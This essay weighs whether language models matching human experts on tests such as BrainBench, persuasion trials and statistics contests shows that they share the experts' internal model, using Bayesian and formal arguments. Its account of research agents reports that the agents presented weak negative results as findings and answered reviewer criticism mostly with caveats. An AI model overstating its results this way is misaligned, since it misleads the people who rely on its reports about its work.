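# Does matching human experts show that a language model shares their internal model?

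## The inference from similar performance to a similar internal model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions come close to the tokens that actually follow in a vast collection of books, articles, websites and computer code. Developers then usually tune the model on people's rankings of its answers because, as Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), next-token prediction does not by itself favour truthful or useful text.

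Some language models have reached expert parity on specialist questions, meaning that their average score equals or exceeds that of a stated group of experts on the same questions. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) found that models told real neuroscience results from altered ones 81.4% of the time, against 63.4% for neuroscientists. One might infer from parity that a model has come to represent the subject as the experts do. Luo and colleagues likened the way models learn to the way scientists pick up the patterns of their field over years of reading. They suspected that models store articles as general patterns "similar to human schemas", but left that as a hypothesis for later work.

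Written out, the reasoning behind the thought has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system performs like experts on questions about some domain.
2. Experts perform as they do because they use an internal model of the domain.
3. The best explanation of similar performance is a similar internal model.
4. So the system has an internal model like the experts'.

The shared-model inference relies on premise 3 to move from outward behaviour to inner workings. Philosophers have long reasoned the same way about people. Nobody observes another person's pain directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, arguably the most common answer to how anyone knows about it is an inference to the best explanation, in which other people's inner lives best explain their behaviour. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, described the general difficulty.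 Suppose a certain inner state produces a certain behaviour in one creature, and a second creature behaves the same way. If some other mechanism could also have produced the behaviour, the resemblance alone is no reason to attribute the first creature's inner state to the second. The inference needs background assumptions about how the two creatures are connected.

### What counts as an internal model

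An internal model is a representation that a person or system holds and uses to produce answers, and whose parts and relations mirror those of the domain. A floor plan mirrors a house in this way. The rectangle marked "kitchen" doesn't look like a kitchen, but it touches the rectangle marked "hall" because the kitchen adjoins the hall, and a gap in the line between them stands for the door. Someone with the plan can work out a route from the bedroom to the back door even if nobody has asked about that route before. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds similar "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events.

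A caretaker with no plan might instead have memorised a long list of questions about the building and their answers. The caretaker and the plan-holder would give the same answer to any question on the list. But if builders walled up a door, the plan-holder could update every route through it by redrawing one line, while the caretaker would have to relearn the affected answers one at a time. The plan-holder has structural knowledge, which is knowledge that a system has by using an internal model. Both have instrumental knowledge, which requires only that a system reliably succeed at its tasks, whatever produces the success. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) attribute instrumental knowledge to language models. They reserve "worldly knowledge" for a stricter variety of structural knowledge whose content must concern the real world.

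Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turned the floor plan into a definition that experimenters can check. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the actual living room. A camera turns the room into input data X (call that step α), and the network turns the data into motor commands Y. Cut the network somewhere in the middle, so that a first part f₁ turns the data into a pattern of internal activations Z and a second part f₂ turns the activations into commands. The model M is the robot's position on a simplified plan of the room. There are now two ways of getting from the room to the plan. One is to look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan directly, a mapping φ. The other goes through the network: take the picture, run the first part, and read the position off the activations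 with a function g. The activations contain the model if the two routes agree:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The network uses the model if the position on the plan is enough to fix what the motors do.

Two restrictions keep this from being trivial. The function g has to be simple, for instance linear, because a sufficiently elaborate g could construct the plan itself, and the network would get credit for it. The model also counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not have recovered it directly from the input. This second condition is harder to meet with text than one might expect, because plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear representation of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. Finding that representation inside a network may therefore reveal little about what the network has computed.

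Li and colleagues define a world model as a representation of the current state of the world, with no mention of accuracy. They note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Their definition also doesn't require the ability to work out what an action would change. Yildirim and Paul use a stricter definition, in which a world model has to capture the causal processes it represents. A network could therefore meet the first definition but not the second, and some disagreements about whether a model "has a world model" arise because the speakers have different definitions in mind.

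### Three conclusions of different strength

The claim that a system has "an internal model like the experts'" can mean several things, which need very different amounts of evidence. The weakest claim is that the system has some internal model of the domain. A stronger claim is that this model has the same structure as the experts'. One person might know a building as a plan and another as a table of walking times between rooms. Both representations capture real relations and can be used to answer new questions, but the relations differ, so the two people will make mistakes on different questions. An even stronger claim is that the system also uses its model by the same process. Two people with identical plans can find the same route in different ways, one tracing forward from the front door and the other backward from the destination.

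*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models "Mimic the Human World Model, Not the World Itself". According to the paper, people write from a highly compressed picture of their surroundings, so a network that learns to predict their writing ends up with similar internal abstractions. The paper bases this on a mathematical analysis of what next-token prediction can recover when hidden concepts generate the text, not on test scores. The argument concerns people in general, so it would take a further step to show that a language model shares the particular model a cardiologist or a tax lawyer uses.

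It is harder to establish that a model and a person use the same process. Millière and Buckner ask whether a network's operations, suitably organised, can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind at an appropriate level of abstraction. Cognitive scientists usually place this question at what David Marr called the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and steps a system uses, rather than the computational level, which covers the problem it solves. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of using language models in linguistics, defends the expectation that models and people will converge on similar mechanisms, and points to parallels between the representations that linguists posit and those that emerge in trained networks. One of the critics, Resnik, compares the models to boxes belonging to aliens and asks why anyone would expect the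 mechanism inside them to correspond to the human one. The reply accepts the comparison as a fair picture of the current situation and agrees that anyone who claims such a correspondence must say which level the claim concerns and what evidence would bear on it.

That evidence is thin even for ordinary language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts language with vision, where researchers can compare the layers of an image-recognition network with a known hierarchy of brain regions. They have no such reference for language, so they have no established standard for what counts as a successful match between model and brain. The paper also cites a reanalysis of brain scans by Feghhi and colleagues which, if correct, undermines the claim that existing model-to-brain scores reveal a shared mechanism. The evidence is presumably even thinner for expertise in a particular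 science or profession, since few people have tried to map it at all.

Critics of the shared-model inference dispute different premises. Premise 1 is that the system performs like experts. Models and experts can have the same average score but perform quite differently, so some critics test this premise by checking whether both get the same questions wrong, or whether a model keeps its score after someone changes the questions. Premise 2 is a claim about people. If a radiologist recognises most fractures from having seen thousands like them, without using a model of the bone, then a machine could match the radiologist perfectly and there would be no expert model for it to share.

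Most of the philosophical debate is about premise 3. People who grant the models only instrumental knowledge think some other explanation of the scores is at least as good as a shared model. Others think performance cannot settle the question, and argue that scores alone cannot be used to rank the explanations. Researchers who study the inside of the networks can test the conclusion directly, without relying on the three premises. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property of the domain from the network's activations, or they alter those activations to see whether the answers change as predicted.

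### The inference in probabilistic form

How far a match should move anyone is a question for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the system's internal model has the same structure as the experts', and let E be the finding that the system matches the experts' performance. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) recommends for reasoning from effects back to causes, the rule is:

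P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the probability of a shared model given the match. The right side contains the probability of a shared model before anyone saw the scores (the prior), the probability of a match if the model is shared, and the probability of a match if it is not.

An example with invented numbers shows which of these matters. Suppose the prior probability that a system shares the experts' model is 0.2, and a system that shares it would match the experts with probability 0.9. If a system without the shared model would still match them with probability 0.6, a match raises the probability of a shared model only slightly, to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. If a system without it would match them with probability only 0.1, a match raises the probability of a shared model to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

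The other inputs have less effect on how strongly the match supports H. Raising P(E | H) from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the weaker result only from 0.27 to 0.29. The prior affects the final probability (starting from 0.5, the two results are 0.60 and 0.90), but the match multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prior. That factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in the weak case and 0.9/0.1, or 9, in the strong one. The dispute over what expert parity shows is therefore largely about P(E | not-H), the chance of matching experts without sharing their model. A match is evidence for a shared model whenever it is more likely with a shared model than without one. To say that parity is no evidence at all, a critic has to claim that the two chances are equal or that the second is larger, which is a much stronger claim than that parity is weak evidence.

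The chance that a system would match the experts even if H were false also depends on what H is. If H is only that the system has some internal model, the rival explanations are things like memorised answers and superficial cues in the wording. If H is that the system's model has the same structure as the experts' model, the rivals also include every accurate model with a different structure, and many of those would match the experts too. Scores that are decent evidence that the system has some internal model can therefore be poor evidence that it has the experts' model.

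Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, give striking evidence that a model can easily match experts without human-like processing. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens from twenty years of neuroscience publications. They trained some versions on normal text and others on text with every character in reverse order, a format from which no person could learn a science. On the same task of telling real results from altered ones, the smallest reversed version equalled the average of 171 neuroscientists and the largest exceeded it. The reversed versions did slightly better than the normal ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the test compared only three model sizes and could easily have missed a real difference.

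This is good evidence that a network can reach expert scores without learning to process language as people do, and the paper urges caution about human-like mechanisms for that reason. It is much weaker evidence about the structure of the network's internal model. Reversing the characters destroys none of the information in the articles, so a network trained on reversed text could in principle have formed the same picture of the brain that neuroscientists have.

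*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) extends this worry to Centaur, a language model that its developers tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. General-purpose models with fairly simple prompting and retrieval fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, in some cases with statistically negligible differences. Several architectures also showed high similarity to human brain scans without any training on the task. The paper concludes that such fits may be "less theoretically informative, than is often assumed". That seems right if the systems reached the same fit by different means. If they all converged on the human way of doing things, the fits would be evidence of a similar internal model. It isn't possible to determine which happened from the fits alone.

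Sober argued that inferring another creature's inner state from one's own makes sense when a common cause, such as shared ancestry or a shared teacher, makes the two resemble each other. He thought computers arguably fail this condition, because people build them to produce certain behaviours and share no ancestors with them. He was writing in 2000, and his examples included chess programs. Unlike those programs, a language model is linked to experts because it learned from text they wrote. That text may pass on the structure of their knowledge, or only enough of its surface to reproduce their answers. The more likely the second is, the more likely a match is without a shared model.

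Doctors use the same formula to interpret a diagnostic test, but they can estimate how often healthy people test positive by testing people they know, on other grounds, to be healthy. The equivalent for expert parity would be to take language models already known to lack the experts' internal model and count how many match the experts anyway, but nobody can identify such models from test scores.

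## Where language models match or exceed experts, and how that was measured

Tests that give models and specialists the same task support the first premise of the shared-model inference, that language models can match experts, but some of these tests are much fairer than others. BrainBench, a neuroscience test that Luo and colleagues published in November 2024, is unusually well documented. The models tested are now old, but the paper describes the experts, the scoring and the checks in enough detail to show what such a comparison can support.

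### BrainBench

Each BrainBench item is a pair of abstracts. One is the real abstract of a study that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The other is a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result but not the background or methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The neuroscientist also had to adjust any later sentences that would have given the change away. The test-taker has to pick the abstract with the real result. The main set has 200 pairs from five subfields, and guessing would get half of them right.

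Luo and colleagues recruited their experts through social media and an email newsletter. Of 202 volunteers, 171 passed the checks, including 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 43 faculty or academic staff. They averaged about ten years in neuroscience. Each person judged only about six of the 200 pairs, so the experts' score of 63.4% comes from 1,011 judgements, roughly five per pair. The fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts in every subfield, although models and experts tended to find different pairs hard. When the researchers kept only the 20% of judgements for which people had rated their own expertise highest, the experts' score rose to 66.2%.

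A group of experts might do better than one. If five people each had a 63.4% chance of being right on every pair, and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. Real experts would probably gain less from voting, because some pairs mislead most of them. Pooling their votes would therefore probably not close the gap.

Nobody asked the models which abstract was real. Luo and colleagues instead compared each model's perplexity on the two versions. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it is computed from the model's next-token probabilities. For a text X of t tokens:

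PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the i-th token after processing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens each time. With a probability of 1/5 for every token, the perplexity would be 5. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, however small the difference. The perplexities may be close because the two versions share most of their words.

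The 81.4% therefore comes from the models' probabilities, and a user might have got a lower score by asking the models directly. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model in words can give less reliable judgements than reading its probabilities, and the versions tuned for conversation scored below the untuned ones. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out many commercial models.

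Luo and colleagues also used the difference in perplexity between the two versions to measure each model's confidence. A larger difference meant a stronger preference for one version. They ranked the pairs by this difference, divided them into 20 bins and found that accuracy tended to rise with confidence for every model. The experts, who rated their confidence on a slider, were also right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call both groups calibrated, using the term loosely. A weather forecaster is strictly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A perplexity difference isn't a probability, so BrainBench can only show that confidence and accuracy rise together.

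The real abstracts may have been in the models' training data, which alone would make those versions less surprising to the models. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this using the ratio between each text's perplexity and how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could compress it. If zlib compresses a passage badly but a model gives it low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in a large training set, showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But for some models the researchers knew which articles were in the training data, and the ratios for those articles overlapped heavily with the ratios for articles that weren't. So the check can detect text that appeared many times in training, but apparently not an article that appeared once.

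Together, several other checks make it unlikely that the models scored well because test abstracts had leaked into their training data. Abstracts from early 2023 had more time to leak, for instance as preprints, yet the models did no better on them than on later ones. One of the models, Galactica, came out in 2022, before the journal had published any of the test abstracts. For *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), the group trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it still reached expert level. Luo and colleagues call that result "superhuman", although the paper's title refers only to matching experts.

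The models evidently used information about the particular study, not only the wording of the altered sentences. When Luo and colleagues showed them only those sentences, without the background and methods, accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience context wasn't enough. But some of the information about the study may have little to do with brains. Scientists write their abstracts after seeing the results, and the opening sentences can hint at those results through the choice of hypothesis or emphasis. A system that picks up such hints could do well on BrainBench without being able to predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run.

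The size of the models' lead also depends on who wrote the alterations. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports a smaller but still clear lead on BrainBench's second set of 100 pairs, whose altered versions came from GPT-4.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of BrainBench with models from 2025 or 2026, but *SciPredict* (2026) ran a similar test of predicting experimental outcomes across the natural sciences. Models got between 14% and 26% right and human experts about 20%, so some models again beat the experts, though none was accurate enough to guide laboratory work. Unlike in BrainBench, the models' confidence didn't track their accuracy, which was about 20% however confident they were. The experts could tell which of their answers to trust, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable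 without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Some of the contrast with BrainBench could come from the method, because a confidence score computed from perplexities, as in BrainBench, needn't agree with a judgement that a model gives in words, as in *SciPredict*.

### Persuasion, virology and medicine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political. To give the human persuaders a fair chance, they offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the stronger groups and let the debaters choose the topics.

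| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |

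The language models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, shifted agreement by about 13 points. The coaching let the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

Most of the models' advantage seems to have come from producing more text. Debaters typically replied with 54 words after a minute and a half, and the models with 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all conditions, that number closely predicted how persuasive a group was, while the claims' accuracy mattered little. The full-speed result is therefore weaker evidence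 for a shared model, since a system can win by producing more text without understanding an audience the way a debater does. The test at human length and speed is a better comparison, and in it the model still tied with some of the best debaters in the world.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity. The canvassers' experience presumably came mostly from spoken conversations, so they may have been less persuasive than usual in a text chat.

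The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test does the same for work with human pathogens. On the second test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for the models it covers, against a human reference of 31% from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio reports that 31% is above the median for expert biologists. The biologists answered only subsets of the questions, tailored to their own specialities, which should have helped them and so makes the models' lead more impressive. But the two groups didn't answer the same set of questions, so the result falls short of expert parity as defined here.

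The evidence from medicine is older and more mixed. *From diagnostics to education*, a review of chatbots in neurology, covers studies in which models performed about as well as human experts on certain tasks. It also covers a study by Cano-Besquet and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4, now several generations old, did not always beat consultants at diagnosis.

### Tasks on which experts did better

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues reused a 2016 contest for statisticians. Entrants had to write a single program that would analyse 7,700 datasets, each resembling a study in which only some people received a treatment, and estimate the treatment's effect on those people. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the right answers. Entrants saw only a description of the data. Nine of the original entries came from teams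 of PhD-level statisticians. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, then the most advanced model for such work, and had it write 20 programs.

Three of the programs didn't run. Eight made errors about as large as those of the middling human entries, and none matched the best human entries. Five failed badly, and two of those had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, and the typical errors of the human entries varied by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The eight more accurate programs all called an existing statistical package. The five that failed badly implemented a different method from scratch and contained subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample wrongly.

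The comparison isn't quite even, because each team chose what to submit, presumably after testing it, whereas the 20 programs were a raw sample that nobody had checked. A statistician working with the model would throw out a program that reported an effect of several billion. Perrett and colleagues anticipate this objection, and cite court filings with invented cases and a service outage at Amazon as evidence that people don't reliably catch such errors. They also argue that consistency is part of expertise. That seems right if the claim is that a model can replace an expert. The eight competent programs give some support to the weaker claim that the model can sometimes produce expert work, though even these were worse than most of the human entries at stating how uncertain their estimates were.

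Models did worse on a longer piece of expert work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents, which are language models set up to run programs and work through many steps by themselves. Each agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and access to the web to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

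The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out the faults, the agents mostly added caveats. An exam on promising approaches to the two questions might well have rated them as experts, even though they failed to judge how much evidence a claim needs and when to start again.

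Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. The agents missed the standard of a good conference, but no human team tried the same questions in six days, so the study can't show whether people would have met that standard under the same limits.

### What makes a comparison with experts sound

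The strength of these comparisons depends on who counts as an expert. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with users of Rosalind, a website that teaches bioinformatics through practice problems. GPT-5.2 solved 80 of the 104 problems, and the share of users who solved a given problem ranged from 25% to 91%. Those users range from beginners to experts, so even a large lead over them would not show that a model matches experts. BrainBench provides a better comparison with experts, but students made 40% of its human judgements, and it tested people on subfields outside their own. Human accuracy rose only from 63.4% overall to 66.2% among the most expert judgements. This suggests that better-chosen experts would have narrowed the gap only a little, provided that people rated their own expertise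 accurately.

The choice of experts affects both the headline result and how strongly it suggests a shared internal model. A less demanding group is easier to match by other means, such as broad recall, so a match without a shared model is more likely.

Time limits and access to tools also affect the comparison. The BrainBench experts were not supposed to look anything up, although a neuroscientist planning an experiment would search the literature first. In the persuasion experiments, a limit on length and speed removed the models' entire lead over the coached debaters. Which limits are fair depends on what the comparison is for. An employer deciding whether to use a model should count its speed, because the employer would benefit from it. Someone asking whether the model shares the experts' internal model should try to remove the effect of speed, because speed could also explain a high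 score.

The format of the questions can greatly change the result. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned thousands of recent scientific advances into several kinds of question. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the technical route behind an advance from four options, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When it had to predict whether an advance would happen, it was right 49.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss. When it had to propose its own way of achieving the advance, it scored about 5 out of 10 overall and only 3.3 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. A score in one format is therefore a poor guide to the others. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the lower scores don't show that the multiple-choice score was meaningless.

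Answer options can help people who know very little, too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes comments from a novice with no background in the subject who worked on the Virology Capabilities Test without a language model. The novice searched through papers, connected the findings to the facts in the question and used the answer choices as boundaries, and compared the process to solving logic puzzles. Someone who has to write a full diagnosis of a failed experiment doesn't have those boundaries. When there are several ways to reach the right answer, a high score is weaker evidence that the test-taker used any particular one.

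Leakage of questions or answers into training data normally inflates a model's score, so it is mainly a problem for results in which the model wins. It threatens the finding that statisticians beat Codex much less. The entrants' code had never been public, but a paper on the contest had been in print since 2019, and the model could have benefited from it. Even so, none of the 20 programs used Bayesian additive regression trees, a family of methods that has consistently done well on this kind of problem. For results in which models win, unpublished questions give the best protection, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but each question needs a willing author and days of expert reviewing. An easier check is to change familiar questions and see whether the score drops.

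Finally, an average can hide the errors that matter most. Perrett and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.2 performed at or above the level of human workers 74.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. That figure doesn't show how bad the work was in the remaining quarter. If someone had marked the statistics programs only as right or wrong, an estimate that was slightly off would have counted the same as one that was off by 100 billion standard deviations.

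Large errors may also be better evidence about internal models than averages are. One mistake in the failed programs was giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error, which someone who understood the weights' purpose would be unlikely to do. Other programs from the same system were competent, but they used a human-written package for the difficult part of the method.

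## The case that matching experts is evidence of a shared model

The simplest argument for a shared model is that success on new questions needs an explanation. Someone flipping a coin would match the models' average score on BrainBench less than once in a billion billion attempts. If the abstracts were also new to the models, recall can't explain the score either. So many right answers would then be a strange coincidence unless the models had captured something about brains that makes those answers right. This is an inference to the best explanation, like inferring other people's inner lives from their behaviour.

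Millière and Buckner take the least flattering explanation, that a language model is a "Blockhead", as their null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. The philosopher Ned Block described this imaginary machine in 1981. It passes for an intelligent adult only because programmers have stored a good reply to anything anyone might ask. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise labels for millions of examples even when the labels are random.

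The best behavioural evidence that a model isn't just using memorised shortcuts comes from new problems that such shortcuts can't solve. In a 2023 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, GPT-4 had to write small text games about everyday tasks, such as building a campfire, after seeing one example game on a different topic. Of its games, 28% ran, and 57% ran when it could correct them after seeing the error messages. Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative evidence" that the model represented how objects interact in the games. Models have improved greatly since then, and it's hard to see how stored replies could explain the engineering that agents did on unpublished research questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

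Even if the Blockhead hypothesis is false, a model could be very different from an expert. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that goes further. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a many-dimensional space. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models' linguistic abilities indicate that the distances and angles in this space approximately mirror human concepts. They cite correlations between networks' representations and people's judgements of how similar words are. But a cardiologist and a layperson would both rate "artery" as closer to "vein" than to "bicycle", so such correlations are little evidence of expertise. Millière and Buckner also think it debatable whether similarities between words are enough, because on the theory of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill draw on, a concept's meaning also depends on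 the inferences people make with it.

### The compression argument

Inference to the best explanation does not show how a network that only predicts text could acquire a model of anything else. The compression argument is one proposed answer. Predicting text is closely related to compressing it. If a predictor gives a token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions therefore reduce the space needed to store the text.

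A network doesn't have room to memorise its training text. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, while the text, at roughly four characters per token, fills about 8 terabytes. The network therefore predicts the text better by learning rules that cover many cases. For example, a table with the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the procedure for adding fits in a few lines. Yildirim and Paul speculate that compression could lead a network to recover the process that generated its training text.

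In specialist writing, the author's internal model is part of the process that produces the text. When a cardiologist writes up a case, her picture of what the heart is doing affects which test she mentions next and which diagnosis she rules out. A network that represented the heart as she does would be better at predicting her next sentence. The compression argument is therefore especially relevant to the experts' own model. A network that recovered that model would also reproduce its mistakes.

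Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover causal models of the world. There are many ways to compress the same text. Several processes also combine to generate text, including the rules of the language, how people pose tasks and the events they write about, and a network might recover some of these without the others. A detailed causal model can take a lot of computation to run, and a coarse one is good enough for most tasks. Yildirim and Paul therefore find it plausible that in most realistic settings models will acquire only partial worldly knowledge. Their clearest example of success was Othello-GPT, a small network trained on more than a million games of a simple board game.

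A network too small to memorise all of its training text can still memorise the small part that appears on a test, so the argument from limited space doesn't remove the need to check for leaked questions.

Scientific articles also report experimental results, including ones the scientists didn't expect. A network that learns to predict articles is therefore fitting those results as well as experts' reasoning. This may help explain how language models could beat neuroscientists at BrainBench. If so, the language models would have learned partly a model of the data, which could differ from the neuroscientists' model wherever the data surprised them.

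### Theorems about capable agents

Compression makes an internal model plausible, but some researchers have tried to prove that a sufficiently capable system must have one. The classic attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that it establishes only that there is an optimal regulator whose response is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial. If a greenhouse needs its heater on at all times, a switch stuck in the "on" position is an optimal regulator. Its response is a deterministic function of the temperature because it never changes, but nobody would say that the switch has a model of the greenhouse. The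 theorem therefore gives almost no support to the inference that a system that matches experts shares their internal model.

Richens and Everitt prove a more substantial result about an agent that has to make a decision, such as whether to flag a patient as high-risk, in an environment of causally connected variables like smoking, disease and symptoms. Someone changes the environment, for instance by curing some of the patients, and tells the agent about the change, and the agent has to keep deciding well without retraining. Its regret is how much value it loses on average compared with the best possible decisions. If the agent has zero regret under every local change to every variable, and under every random mixture of such changes, its decisions determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the outcome.

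An ideal doctor's decisions can reveal how likely a disease is and whether smoking affects it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that flagging a patient who has the disease earns 3 points and flagging one who doesn't loses 1 point. A doctor who can't examine the patients should then flag all of them whenever the chance of disease is above 1/4. Now suppose she hears that a visiting team has cured some fraction of the ward, chosen at random. If an ideal doctor would stop flagging patients exactly when that fraction reaches one half, the chance of disease before the cure must have been 1/2, because half of that is 1/4. An observer can then repeat the test after everyone on the ward has been made to give up smoking. If the doctor would now stop at a different fraction, smoking affects the disease.

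The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine the outcome, which fits diagnosis and question-answering better than treatment. It holds for "almost all" environments, except those where the numbers cancel exactly. If the agent has some regret, the observer recovers only an approximate causal model, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

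Richens and Everitt apply the result to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there, she needs a good approximate model of how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model. This is probably the best formal argument for a shared model. If the doctor and the AI both adapt almost perfectly, both models must be close to the truth, and therefore to each other.

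Matching experts is a much weaker condition than the theorem requires, though. An ordinary test has a fixed set of questions and doesn't cover every possible change to the domain. Matching experts also doesn't imply low regret, because the experts may be far from perfect, as the neuroscientists were on BrainBench. Two systems with the neuroscientists' score could both have poor models of the brain, with different flaws.

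In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a related result about agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can observe the state completely. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in a row, or of a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that an action leads from one given state to another, an algorithm can use the agent's choices to produce an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

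|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The algorithm offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, one could ask a robot to choose between getting a sticky door to open at most 69 times in 100 tries and at least 70 times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely, so the number at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the door opens. More tries give a finer estimate. For a perfect agent and an outcome with probability 0.5, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. For an outcome with probability 0.01, the maximum error when n is 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

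Richens and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails for agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in their very next step, because nothing about the environment's probabilities can be recovered from those agents' choices. Answering a multiple-choice question is closer to this case than to pursuing a long chain of goals, although the comparison is rough. The theorem is more relevant to long projects, such as those that Kirgis and colleagues set their agents, but the evidence that agents match experts on such projects is weaker.

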